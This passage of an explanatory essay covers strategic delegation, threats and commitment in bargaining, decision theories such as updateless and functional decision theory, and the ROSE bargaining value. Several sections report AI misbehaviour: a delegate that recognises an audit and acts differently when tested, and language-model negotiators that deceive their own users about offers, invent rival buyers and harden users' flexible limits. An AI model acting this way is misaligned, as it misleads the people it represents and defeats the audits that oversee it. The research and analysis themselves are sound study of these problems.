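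An auditor can test the copy's behaviour in simulated talks. If the copy refuses every offer below 70 across 100 independent trials, the buyer can be about 95 percent confident that it gives in less than 3 percent of the time. But this holds only if the real talks resemble the trials. A copy that can recognise a test could refuse an offer of 60 during the audit and accept the same offer from the buyer.

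Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's outputs by studying its internals, which could in principle expose a system that behaves differently when tested. To confirm a commitment, the buyer would also need evidence that nothing it could say would get the seller to accept less than 70. Finding the part of the network that represents the seller's minimum would not show that.

It may be easier to put the commitment outside the network. A few lines of ordinary code could block any sale below 70, whatever the network proposes. The buyer could read those lines, and attestation could confirm that the seller's machine had loaded them. DiGiovanni mentions the related idea of surrounding an AI with software that keeps its basic commitments separate from the part that can renegotiate them. This approach works much better for a minimum price than for a change of preferences, because if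 Bob makes himself want to punish refusals, there may be no line of code that Alice can check.

Even if the buyer can confirm that a delegate will never accept 60, the owner may have a second delegate with no minimum price, ready to take over if the first fails to make a sale.

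## Experiments on delegated bargaining

Models of delegation usually assume that a delegate does what its contract rewards and that the other side predicts this. In laboratory experiments, human delegates and their opponents often behave differently. Researchers have recently begun similar experiments with language models that negotiate for a user.

### Proposers who use delegates

In another version of Fershtman and Gneezy's ultimatum experiment, the delegate acted for the proposer instead of the responder. The proposer's share rose whether the rules required a delegate or only allowed one. The delegate's pay did not come out of the money the players were dividing. An ultimatum offer is already final, so the delegate gave the proposer no extra power to commit.

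*Lying about Delegation* suggests two other explanations. Responders may stop blaming the proposer for a poor offer, or they may not want to punish the delegate by refusing it. If so, a proposer could gain just by claiming to have delegated.

The experiment in *Lying about Delegation* tested this with 255 participants at a French business school. The proposer had 200 units and could offer the responder either 80 or 30. A proposer who admitted making the decision had to offer 80 and kept 120. A proposer who falsely claimed to have delegated it offered 30, paid the supposed delegate 10 and kept 160. If responders always accept 80, lying earns the proposer more on average when responders accept more than 75 percent of offers of 30.

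In a separate trial without delegates, responders accepted an offer of 30 only 54 percent of the time. Responders accepted poor offers more readily when proposers could lie about delegating, and most readily when the delegates could refuse to cooperate. One in five delegates refused to help a dishonest proposer. Perhaps responders found a claim to have delegated more believable when it required someone else's cooperation.

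Delegates don't always favour the proposer. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (2015), Choy, Hamman and colleagues found that proposals were significantly higher when principals had to hire an agent than when they made the proposals themselves. They think the responders' power to reject offers and the agents' contracts help explain the difference from earlier results. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), the intermediaries had no stake in the outcome. The lowest offer responders would accept was about the same whether the proposer set the offer or left it to the intermediary.

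These effects seem to depend on what responders think is fair and whom they blame. A responder that cared only about money would accept a low offer from anyone, so a proposer might gain nothing by sending a delegate.

### Limits set by principals

Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, studied longer negotiations and found that agents made them substantially less efficient. The two sides had private information about value and cost, and a principal could set a binding price limit before sending an agent to bargain. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, talks failed 6 percent of the time when principals met face to face and about 15 percent when a principal had one chance to instruct an agent. The side with an agent got a larger share, especially if the principal and agent could consult four times.

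An agent therefore has to win a noticeably better price to be worth sending. Suppose two principals bargaining in person would split 100 equally but fail to reach a deal 6 percent of the time, so each expects 47. If one side sends an agent and the failure rate rises to 15 percent, that side needs about 55 from each completed deal to still expect 47, and the other side then expects only about 38.

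The way principals paid their agents had little effect on how often talks failed. Principals set tighter limits for agents on a fixed fee than for those on commission, and the limits were the main cause of failure. These results are closer to Cai and Cont's model of minimum prices than to Kirstein's model of pay, although neither form of pay included Kirstein's bonus for failure.

A limit can also influence a delegate when it allows the offer the delegate would have made anyway. The 2022 ultimatum experiment had about forty participants per setting. Some proposers suggested an offer to the intermediary, and others set a maximum or minimum. The intermediaries treated a limit much like a suggestion, even when they could have made their preferred offer without breaking it. A seller who sets a minimum of 50 only to rule out very bad deals may therefore end up with a delegate who aims for 50.

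*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested the theory that owners can gain by rewarding managers for sales. The owners of two competing firms chose between a contract that paid the manager for profit and one that added a sales bonus. In theory they should choose the bonus, but they rarely did.

The owners were right to avoid the bonus, because managers with different contracts did not play as the theory predicted. As in the earlier output example, a bonus helps the owner only if the rival firm responds by producing less.

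### Language models that negotiate for a user

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight language models across seven games. In some games the agents haggled over the price of a single item, and in others they divided goods that each side valued differently. Both sides used the same model in each negotiation.

In half the negotiations, neither agent had a user, and each had its side's payoffs in its instructions. In the other half, one agent had a user, played by another language model. That agent first talked with its user to learn what the user wanted, could consult the user privately during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to any deal.

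Pan and colleagues call it preference hardening when an agent presents a user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit. In one case, the user described its preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents did this in 17.35 percent of negotiations with a user present and 2.92 percent of those without one.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified these cases by reading the transcripts. To check its accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, which is good, though the sample is small. The design may also account for part of the increase, because a user who talks about targets gives the agent more flexible preferences to harden than a list of payoffs does.

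Agents with a user also opened more aggressively, by 0.30 standard deviations on average. The effect varied a lot between games, and in one they opened less aggressively. In six of the seven games, agents with a user made smaller concessions from one offer to the next, largely because they made more offers (5.0 on average, compared with 2.9 without a user). An agent that moves from 90 to 70 in two steps concedes 10 each time, while one that takes four steps concedes 5.

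The side with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gains were largest in a game about the price of one good (35.8 percent) and one about dividing $100 (25.9 percent). In those games, any change to the deal that helps one side hurts the other. Having a user made no significant difference in the two games where each side valued several goods differently. Those games also reward finding trades that help both sides, and tougher bargaining does not necessarily find them.

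Preference hardening probably did not cause much of this gain, because its correlation with payouts was only 0.08, compared with 0.39 for more aggressive opening offers. The correlation could understate the effect of hardening, since agents may harden preferences when talks are already going badly. It still gives little reason to think that an agent helps its user by exaggerating the user's limits.

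Pan and colleagues then varied how much the user participated. The table also gives rates of what they call misaligned behaviour, which includes false reports, made-up urgency and promises about things that were not up for negotiation.

| User's role | Change in payout | Misaligned behaviour towards the user | Misaligned behaviour towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
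| Takes part only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Gives only passive replies | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| No user | Baseline | Not possible | 2.6% |

A user who gave only replies such as "I'll leave it to you" did not improve the payout, so the gain seems to come from what users told their agents. In a further test with four of the models, having a user raised payouts by 24.0 percent when the user had to consent to a deal and by 22.5 percent when the agent could accept one alone. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from the user's power to reject a deal, and Putnam's account of negotiators with a difficult legislature at home doesn't explain it well.

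The simulated user may also have given its agent unusually good bargaining advice. In one transcript, it told the agent to open with a strong but negotiable proposal and to concede the least valuable goods first. The agents' gains also depended on which model played the user. In the game about dividing $100, three agent models gained 24.9 percent on average with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user, but only 10.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. A person who knows less about bargaining might help the agent less.

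Some of the misaligned behaviour involved false claims about the alternatives to a deal. For example, one agent threatened to turn to other buyers when the game had none. This was a form of made-up urgency towards the other side, which occurred in 0.2 percent of negotiations without a user and 0.9 percent of those with one. Although this behaviour is rare, anyone who bargains with an AI agent has reason to ask for proof of a rival offer.

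Agents also gave their own users false information. One pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another told its user that an offer included two hats and a ball when it included only the hats. The user agreed, but rejected the deal when it saw the actual terms. A delegate can therefore change what its principal will accept by misreporting the talks, without changing the principal's preferences or fallback.

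The rate of misaligned behaviour towards users ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the models, misaligned behaviour had almost no correlation with payouts. Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than a successful tactic.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

The users in Pan and colleagues' experiment had to negotiate through an agent, but people may not want to hand over a negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided whether to accept it.

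Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An Advisor recommended a move that the player could change, a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a Delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. All three used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could decline the help on any turn.

The table gives each group's change in total gains, as a share of the most the group could have earned, compared with groups that had no AI help. Those groups achieved 53.7 percent of the maximum.

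| Help available | Change in group gains | Players who preferred it for future games | Proposals made with its help | Joint gain per completed trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 44.0% | 54.9% | 2.94 |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15.2% | 43.4% | 2.82 |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19.3% | 48.5% | 3.20 |

The other 21.4 percent of players preferred no help. More than twice as many players preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate, although groups did best on average when they could use the Delegate. Players who liked the Advisor often mentioned keeping control.

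The evidence that the Delegate raised group gains is only suggestive. The p-value was 0.033, or 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the comparison group. Groups with the Delegate also reached an estimated 62.1 percent of the maximum, more than the 59.5 percent that AI agents reached when they made every move in simulations, even though people used the Delegate for only about half their proposals. The true gain may well be smaller than the estimated 8.4 points.

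Zhu and colleagues think the Advisor and Coach helped less because people filtered out good suggestions. When players asked the Advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29.4 percent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5 percent of those who received coaching on an offer changed it. But players had just 60 seconds to propose a trade, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, which left people using the Advisor or Coach less time to decide. A slower game might have given a different result.

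The other players could not see who was using the Delegate, so its apparent advantage did not come from commitment. It also did not seem to come from taking more of the gains. In games where the Delegate was available, players who never used it for a proposal earned 21.8 percent of the group's maximum on average, compared with 20.1 percent for those who did. Players in groups with no AI help earned 17.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues caution that better bargainers may have chosen to play without help, but there is no sign that the Delegate exploited the players who did not use it.

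### Exaggerated limits and self-modification

An agent that presents its owner's preference as a firm limit changes what the other side is told, but not necessarily what the agent will accept. Suppose the owner of the machine hopes for 70 but would take less, and the agent tells the buyer that 70 is non-negotiable. If the buyer doubts this and offers 60, the agent can still accept. But if the buyer values the machine at 65 and believes the agent, the buyer will leave. The owner then gets 20 from the scrap dealer instead of the Nash price of 42.50. An exaggerated limit can therefore lose a sale, as a binding one can, but it doesn't prevent the agent from accepting a low offer from a buyer who doubts it.

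Inventing a buyer likewise leaves the agent's real fallback unchanged. In Pan and colleagues' games, the rules fixed what each side received without a deal, and the agents could not rewrite their own preferences. The games show that AI delegates sometimes misstate their limits and alternatives, but not that they would alter themselves to gain leverage. In the language-model test of surrogate goals, the researchers made the changes, not the agents.

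An experiment could test whether an agent seeks leverage by letting it bind itself to a minimum price before the talks and varying whether the buyer can see that minimum. An agent that wants leverage should bind itself only when the buyer can see the minimum. An agent that bound itself equally often in both cases would probably just have a habit of acting tough.

The experiment could also vary the scrap dealer's price, much as the 1989 outside option experiment varied what human bargainers could get elsewhere. If the dealer paid 70, the seller would have no reason to bind itself to that price.

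## Refusing threats from committed agents

An agent gains nothing by making its threat believable if the target refuses anyway. In the earlier example, Bob benefits from binding himself to harm Alice only if she is less than about 32 percent likely to refuse. The same applies if he builds a delegate that will harm her for him.

If Bob knows in advance that Alice will refuse, he does better not to threaten her, and she gets 25 from the ordinary bargain instead of the −5 she would get by giving in.

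Refusing can be her better policy even if Bob predicts her imperfectly. Suppose he reads her policy correctly 90 percent of the time and threatens her whenever he thinks she would give in. If she always refuses, he threatens her 10 percent of the time and she averages 12.5. If she always gives in, he threatens her 90 percent of the time and she averages −2. Refusing is better as long as he reads her correctly more than about 81 percent of the time.

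Reputation can add to the benefit of refusing. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the strongest effect for a target is that giving in encourages others to extort it. Reputation also matters to the threatener, since carrying out one threat makes the next more credible. The essay suggests that such signals hurt threateners more often than they help, but describes this as far from clear.

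Refusing is difficult because Alice has to do it after receiving the threat, when she loses 5 if she pays and 100 if she doesn't. If she waits until then to decide, she will pay, and Bob can foresee this. Her plan to refuse fails Selten's test of subgame perfection for the same reason that Bob's plan to harm her does.

### Decision theories that recommend refusal

Some philosophers and AI researchers think a rational agent would refuse a committed agent's threat without having to bind itself. They reject causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose whichever act will cause the best results from now on.

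*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who has obtained the code of a wealthy trading AI and can predict its behavior. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. Being cautious, the researcher will release it only if the AI is almost certain to pay. An AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because the virus is already out and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, but would not have released it if the AI were going to refuse.

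Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by having the agent choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it saw the virus. "Never pay" beats "always pay" by that standard, so the agent refuses even after seeing the virus.

Choosing a policy is not enough if the researcher copied the AI's code before the AI could change itself. A causal agent then assumes it can no longer influence the researcher's prediction, so if it is sure the researcher expects it to pay, it will turn down a modification that would make it refuse. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend $49 million to avoid the modification, since being able to give in will save it $50 million once the virus is out. To get this case right, the agent has to recognise that the copy will reason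 as it does, so if it decides to accept the modification, the researcher will have predicted that.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) centers on the connection between an agent's decision and an accurate prediction of it. The paper compares the agent and the prediction to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither causes the other's answer, but they must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore asks which output of its decision procedure would be best, taking into account everyone who has predicted that output.

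A third rule, evidential decision theory, tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news. This leaves the agent open to extortion by someone with no power to harm it. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and sends a demand for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. Once the message arrives, paying would be good news, because it would mean there was no scandal. An AI that pays for this reason loses $100.2 million on average, including losses from scandals, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

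An agent may not need an unusual decision theory to resist threats. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent following causal decision theory can commit in advance to resisting exploitation. Soares and Fallenstein agree that this theory favours building agents that refuse threats, so a principal who follows it would want a delegate that refuses them. Causal decision theory and its alternatives give different advice mainly when the threatener predicts the agent's response from information that predates the agent's first chance to commit.

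The newer theories also have unfinished foundations. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different result. A philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal recommended major revisions. He explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks their account is wrong.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

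Derek Parfit and David Gauthier had argued over the same question for years. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit describes two people who share a desert island and cannot deceive each other. One has a bomb and, to enslave the other, becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. This should work, since the first knows that a threat would now be useless. But in a careless moment the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up over a coconut.

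Parfit thinks that the second person was right to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational to keep the coconut. Gauthier at first held that if it was rational to acquire a disposition, it was rational to act on it, even in this case. He later made an exception for dispositions that turn out to have made one's life worse. Parfit replies with a case in which ignoring threats has already saved the second person's life and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has still been worth having overall, but Parfit sees no reason for the second person to act on it now and die.

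Parfit accepts that the target of a threat may gain by changing himself. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats can no longer influence him. While the drug lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks taking the drug was rational, but he denies that this makes burning the manuscripts rational.

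This disagreement affects bargaining if the target can still undo its disposition to ignore threats. A threat-ignorer that agrees with Parfit has a reason to undo it as soon as a serious threat arrives. If the threatener knows this and the target can act on that reason, the disposition won't deter the threat.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, applies a similar test to the threatener. Two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops helping. If the threat fails and the first farmer carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than never threatening and maintaining the lane alone. Gauthier concludes that it is normally irrational to carry out a single failed threat, so a rational agent who knows this cannot sincerely make such a threat. This conclusion retreated from his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

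A policy of making threats can still pass Gauthier's test. If Bob has gained 30 from each of ten successful threats, he can lose 65 by carrying out an eleventh and still be 235 better off than if he had never adopted the policy, so Gauthier's account allows him to carry it out. The account rules out what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. He suggests that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats, and that fully rational people might have no use for threats.

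Self-modification gets around Gauthier's limit. A successor built to carry out an apocalyptic threat won't first check whether the policy has been worthwhile. Before building it, its creator can still judge whether the policy would be worthwhile, based on how the target is likely to respond.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A target can discourage unfair demands without refusing every one. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, a fair split is 50 each, and both get nothing if the talks fail. If one side demands 60, the other can accept with a probability just under 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 50, so it would have done better to ask for half. In general, the probability of accepting must be below the demander's fair share divided by its demand, so for a demand of 80 it must be below 5/8.

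The table gives the averages at the limit.

| Demand | Highest chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Target's average | Average loss from failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83.3% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

A target that refused every unfair demand would get nothing from the last three, while one that always gave in would get 40, 20 and 10 but would invite more such demands. The rule is a compromise between these two policies. Nearly all of the loss under it falls on the target, because the demander averages almost as much as it would have got from a fair offer.

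The target's probability of accepting should be a little further below the limit for larger demands, so that demanding more gets the demander less on average. If the target accepts a demand for 60 with a probability of 82 percent and a demand for 80 with a probability of 60 percent, the demander averages 49.2 and 48. The demander also has to believe that the target will choose at random, since a target offered 40 would always rather take it than get nothing.

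Alice can treat Bob's threat the same way. He gets 65 from the ordinary bargain and would get 95 if she paid, so she should pay with a probability just under 65/95, or about 68 percent. He is then no better off for having committed himself to the threat. But if he threatens her anyway, she averages −35, compared with −5 if she always paid and −100 if she always refused.

### When the threatener can no longer back down

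Refusal is hardest to defend once the threatener has already modified itself, or built a successor, to carry out the threat if Alice refuses. By then, nothing she does can persuade the committed agent to drop the threat.

Supporters of refusal reply that her response should still depend on how the stone got there. If it rolled down a hill on its own, she should get out of the way, since her willingness to move didn't set it rolling. If someone pushed it because they expected her to move, she should treat it as a threat from that person. Although the stone cannot respond to her policy, the person could have taken that policy into account when deciding whether to push it.

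In the game of Chicken, if the other car left the factory without a steering wheel, a driver should swerve every time and lose 10. If the other driver removed the wheel to win, she should swerve with a probability just under 10/11, so that removing it gains him nothing on average. She then averages about −18. The two cars look the same on the road, and swerving is the safer choice once she meets either one.

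Whether this policy benefits Alice depends on how many threateners it deters. Suppose some of the Bobs she might meet will threaten her whatever her policy is, while the rest will do so only if they gain by it. Always giving in gets her −5 from all of them. Always refusing gets her 25 from those she deters and −100 from the others, so it is better only if fewer than 24 percent can't be deterred. Giving in 68 percent of the time is better than always giving in if fewer than half can't be deterred.

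The case for refusing is much weaker if the harm is severe. If Bob could make Alice lose 1,000 instead of 100 and demanded the same payment, always refusing would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 3 percent of threateners could not be deterred. Paying 68 percent of the time would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 9 percent could not be deterred. An agent facing a catastrophic threat therefore needs to be very confident that its policy influences the people who make such threats.

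Alice's refusal alone may also have little effect on whether Bob builds his successor. If he builds it before he knows whom it will meet, he will consider how targets respond on average. If only one target in a hundred refuses, building it is still worthwhile, and the one who refuses loses 95 more than she would by paying. Bob would be deterred if about a third of targets refused. A functional decision theorist might say that Alice's choice determines what everyone who reasons as she does will choose. But DiGiovanni argues that agents who share a decision theory may still model a problem differently or notice different evidence, so they may choose differently.

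### Telling a threat from an honest fallback

An agent that refuses threats should still take the other party's ordinary alternatives into account. If the seller of the machine has a bid of 70 from a second dealer, it will reject the buyer's offer of 60 and sell to that dealer. The buyer would be foolish to hold out at 60 on principle, because the seller is rejecting the offer to get a better price, not to punish the buyer.

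Gauthier's definition captures part of the difference by requiring that a threatened act hurt the target and also leave the person who carries it out worse off than if he had not. Bob's harmful option qualifies because he gives up the 40 he could get by ignoring Alice. But once he has made himself want to punish refusals, he prefers harming her to ignoring her, so his threat looks like an honest statement of what he would do anyway.

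Alice therefore has to consider where the preference came from. If Bob acquired it to influence people like her, her policy should be to treat it as a threat. If he has always been spiteful, refusing to give in is as pointless as refusing to dodge a boulder. But Bob has an incentive to claim he was always spiteful, and agents that give in to natural spite encourage others to hide that they acquired theirs deliberately. Records of how an agent was trained or modified could help, if Alice can trust them.

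Under this definition, refusing an offer can also be a threat, since a party that turns down 40 out of 100 gives up 40 and deprives the other side of 60. Calling the demand for 60 extortion and the refusal a defence requires a standard for what each side was entitled to. Some bargaining rules, including the ROSE value, are meant to provide one.

### Disagreement over what is fair

Two parties can disagree about fairness without either trying to exploit the other. In the machine case, a buyer who follows the outside option principle offers 50. A seller who follows the Nash formula thinks 60 is fair, which would leave the buyer with a gain of 40 instead of 50. Under the rule for unfair offers, the seller accepts the offer of 50 with a probability just under 80 percent. The sale therefore fails about one time in five, even though both sides have followed a respectable theory of bargaining.

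The rule also works for a party with an inflated idea of its fair share. A responder who thinks it deserves 90 out of 100 would accept an equal split only 20 percent of the time. If the other side takes this policy as given, it does best to offer 90. The demand therefore works like any other commitment to 90, even if the responder calls it fair.

Yudkowsky has proposed a less wasteful way to handle such disagreements, which DiGiovanni examines. After a clash, each side makes counteroffers that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the offers meet. For example, a party that thinks 50 is fair and faces a demand for 60 might accept 40 if the other side took only 49 and they threw away the remaining 11. The side that demanded 60 still gets less than 50, but the other gets 40 for certain instead of an average of 33.3.

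DiGiovanni objects that an aggressive agent may not take part in a procedure that makes clashes less damaging. If the agent expects its opponent to back down, it has little to gain from the procedure, because the opponent might make bolder demands once clashes are less damaging. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the aggressive agent had not taken part.

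### Two agents that both refuse to yield

Suppose Bob commits to a threat on Monday and Alice adopts a policy of refusing threats on Tuesday. If Alice is updateless, she doesn't accept that her policy came too late to deter him. She can say that she is acting on the policy she would have chosen before she knew about his commitment, and that he should have predicted it.

But Bob can make the same argument. Before he knew anything about Alice, carrying out his threats may have looked like the best policy, and on this view he shouldn't abandon it just because he has learned that she refuses. Each now expects the other to adapt.

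DiGiovanni thinks the main weakness in the case for refusal is that the opponent may not adjust to it. A policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones avoids conflict if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its best response. But an agent that follows the policy deliberately avoids adjusting to its opponent, and it shouldn't be confident that the opponent will adjust instead. He argues that two updateless agents are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves.

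In the version of Chicken described earlier, a driver who thinks the other is more than 90 percent likely to swerve has a higher expected payoff from going straight. If both drivers start with that belief and refuse to let anything they learn about each other change their plans, they crash, even though each followed the best policy according to their initial beliefs. Commitment races can begin in the same way.

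Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes this as a trade-off that no decision theory removes. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about an opponent can avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit that by committing to an aggressive demand. An agent that ignores the information is harder to exploit but more likely to crash. Defenders of updateless reasoning point out that an updateless agent can still learn anything, because it decides in advance how to use each piece of information. Soto agrees, but this only moves the difficulty to the advance decision, which depends on the agent's early beliefs about whom it will face.

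Soto concludes that advanced AI systems could reasonably settle on different degrees of updatelessness, and puts the chance that most will converge on the same degree below 50 percent. Some may learn which kinds of information are usually safe to act on before they get caught in a commitment race, but others could commit too early to learn this.

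## Bargaining rules that ignore manufactured threats

An agent that accepts fair offers and resists unfair ones needs a rule for telling them apart. The CoCo value would be a bad rule for Alice, because it counts Bob's demand for 95 as fair once he has the means to harm her. A better rule would give Bob nothing extra for acquiring a threat, but would still reward a seller for finding a second buyer.

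### Fallbacks that each side would choose anyway

The simplest idea is to count only fallbacks that are best responses to each other, which gives Bob 65 whether or not he has the harmful option.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* recommends a version in which the parties can still coordinate on a correlated equilibrium after the talks fail. In a correlated equilibrium, both sides respond to a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying it. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any random mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

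These mixtures also give the parties more fallbacks to argue about. In Chicken, one equilibrium has the first driver going straight while the second swerves, for payoffs of 10 and −10, and another has the roles reversed. Any lottery between these two equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. Since the drivers' payoffs can never total more than 0, the rule allows the first driver any payoff from −10 to 10. A reader of the essay suggests bargaining over which fallback to use, but this helps only if each round of bargaining narrows the choice.

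Gains among three or more parties are usually divided by the Shapley value, which depends on what each coalition could earn by itself. This raises a further problem, because the Shapley value doesn't specify what the other parties do when a coalition leaves, and that can change what the coalition earns. Suppose three firms have no production costs and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If all three compete separately, each earns 9, but if two of them act as one, the third earns 16.

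Small changes in payoffs can also greatly change the rule's outcome. If harming Alice were worth 39 to Bob, he would still rather ignore her and would get 65. If it were worth 41, the disagreement point would be −100 for her and 41 for him, and he would get 115.5.

### The ROSE value when only one side acts

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value avoids these jumps. It is easiest to understand in a game like Alice and Bob's, where Bob chooses what happens and Alice can only pay him. Bob gets the most he could secure for himself, and Alice gets the rest of the largest total payoff they could reach together.

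Bob can secure 40 by ignoring Alice, and together they can get at most 90, so he gets 40 and she gets the remaining 50. He helps her and she pays him 10, or a cent more to give him a reason to agree. The harmful option changes neither the 40 nor the 90, so it doesn't raise his payoff. Under the CoCo value, the same option raises his payoff from 65 to 95.

In games of this kind, only the ROSE value satisfies five axioms:

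- Each party gets at least its security level.
- Adding an option that duplicates what a party can already do changes nothing.
- The parties reach the largest total.
- Bob never loses by gaining options.
- Nothing changes if Bob gains the power to destroy payoffs at no extra cost, whatever else he does.

The proof builds up the game in stages. At first, Bob has only two options. He can help Alice, which gives her 60 and him 30, or press a button that gives her 50 and him 40. Alice can't get less than 50, and Bob can secure 40. These add up to 90, the largest possible total, so Alice must get exactly 50 and Bob exactly 40.

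If Bob can also destroy any amount of either party's payoff, the division stays the same by the fifth axiom. If he then regains the options of ignoring Alice and harming her, the division still stays the same by the second axiom, because he could already produce both results. Pressing the button and destroying 50 of her payoff gives the same result as ignoring her, and destroying 150 of hers and 40 of his own instead gives the same result as harming her.

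The last step removes the button and the power to destroy. Bob now has fewer options, so by the fourth axiom he gets at most 40. He can still secure 40 by ignoring Alice, so he gets exactly 40 and she gets the remaining 50.

The fourth axiom is a restricted form of the one that fails in Chicken, where being able to steer can leave a driver worse off. The restricted form is much more plausible because Alice has no moves she could use to exploit Bob's extra options.

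### Two or more active parties

When both sides can act, the ROSE value imagines that chance decides who moves first. The first mover fixes its action and expects the other to respond selfishly unless paid to do something else. It therefore pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total. Write E1 for the most that party 1 can keep in this way, E2 for the same amount when party 2 moves first, and V for the largest total the parties could reach together. The second mover then proposes the best joint plan, guarantees the first mover what it could have kept, and takes the rest. Averaging over the two orders gives party 1

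(V + E1 − E2)/2.

In the example of the two hot-dog sellers, if the first seller moves first, it goes to the beach. The second would follow and earn $100, compared with $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $20 to go to the airport instead and keeps $580.

If the second seller moves first, it also chooses the beach. The first seller would earn $300 by following it there and $240 at the airport, so the second pays the first $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140. The first then proposes the better plan, in which it takes the beach and the second takes the airport. Under this plan, the first guarantees the second $140 and keeps the other $540. Averaged over who moves first, the payoffs are $560 for the first seller and $120 for the second, compared with CoCo values of $440 and $240.

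The same answer follows if the two sellers have self-serving ideas of fairness. Suppose the first thinks the second deserves only $100, and the second thinks the first deserves only $540. If each holds the other to that amount, perhaps by accepting larger demands only some of the time, they earn $640 in total, which is $40 less than the $680 available. Splitting that $40 equally gives them $560 and $120.

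A weapon that lowers the other side's payoff by 100 whatever that side does gains its owner nothing. The total falls by 100, but so does the other side's selfish payoff, so the owner can keep the same amount as without the weapon.

The ROSE rule does reward a party for improving its own fallback. Suppose two parties are bargaining over 100, neither can demand more than the whole, and both fallbacks are 0. Each gets 50. If party 1 raises its own fallback to 20, party 2 can ask for at most 80, and party 1 gets 60, as under the Nash formula. If party 1 instead lowers party 2's fallback to −20, party 1 still gets 60 under the Nash formula but only 50 under the ROSE rule. Party 1 could already ask for all 100, so making failure worse for party 2 doesn't let party 1 ask for more.

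With more than two parties, the rule gives each party what it adds to the group of those ahead of it, averaged over all possible orders. An earlier version treated coalitions as two large players and could leave someone below its security level. For example, suppose one member of a house is a bomb that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, and everyone else would much rather it didn't. The bomb is a burden to nearly every coalition, because whichever coalition has it must compensate it. The earlier version therefore gave the bomb only a little more than −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by exploding.

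In games with money, the final version provably maximizes the total payoff, gives everyone at least their security level, and makes unconditional means of destruction have no effect. Small changes in what the parties want also have only limited effects. The uniqueness proof covers the game where only one side acts. An extension to two active players needs axioms that are less natural, and nobody has proved that a solution always exists in games without money.

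### Threats that still work and bakers who go unpaid

The rule is much weaker against conditional harm. Suppose Alice can farm her field, which gives her 50 and Bob nothing, or flood it, which gives her 10 and Bob 30 from fishing. Bob has no useful moves, so the ROSE value gives Alice all 50. He then builds a device that reduces her payoff by 100 if she farms but does nothing if she floods. If Bob moves first, he can activate the device and get 30, because Alice would then rather flood the field. If she moves first, she farms and keeps 50. On average, Bob gets 15 and Alice gets 35.

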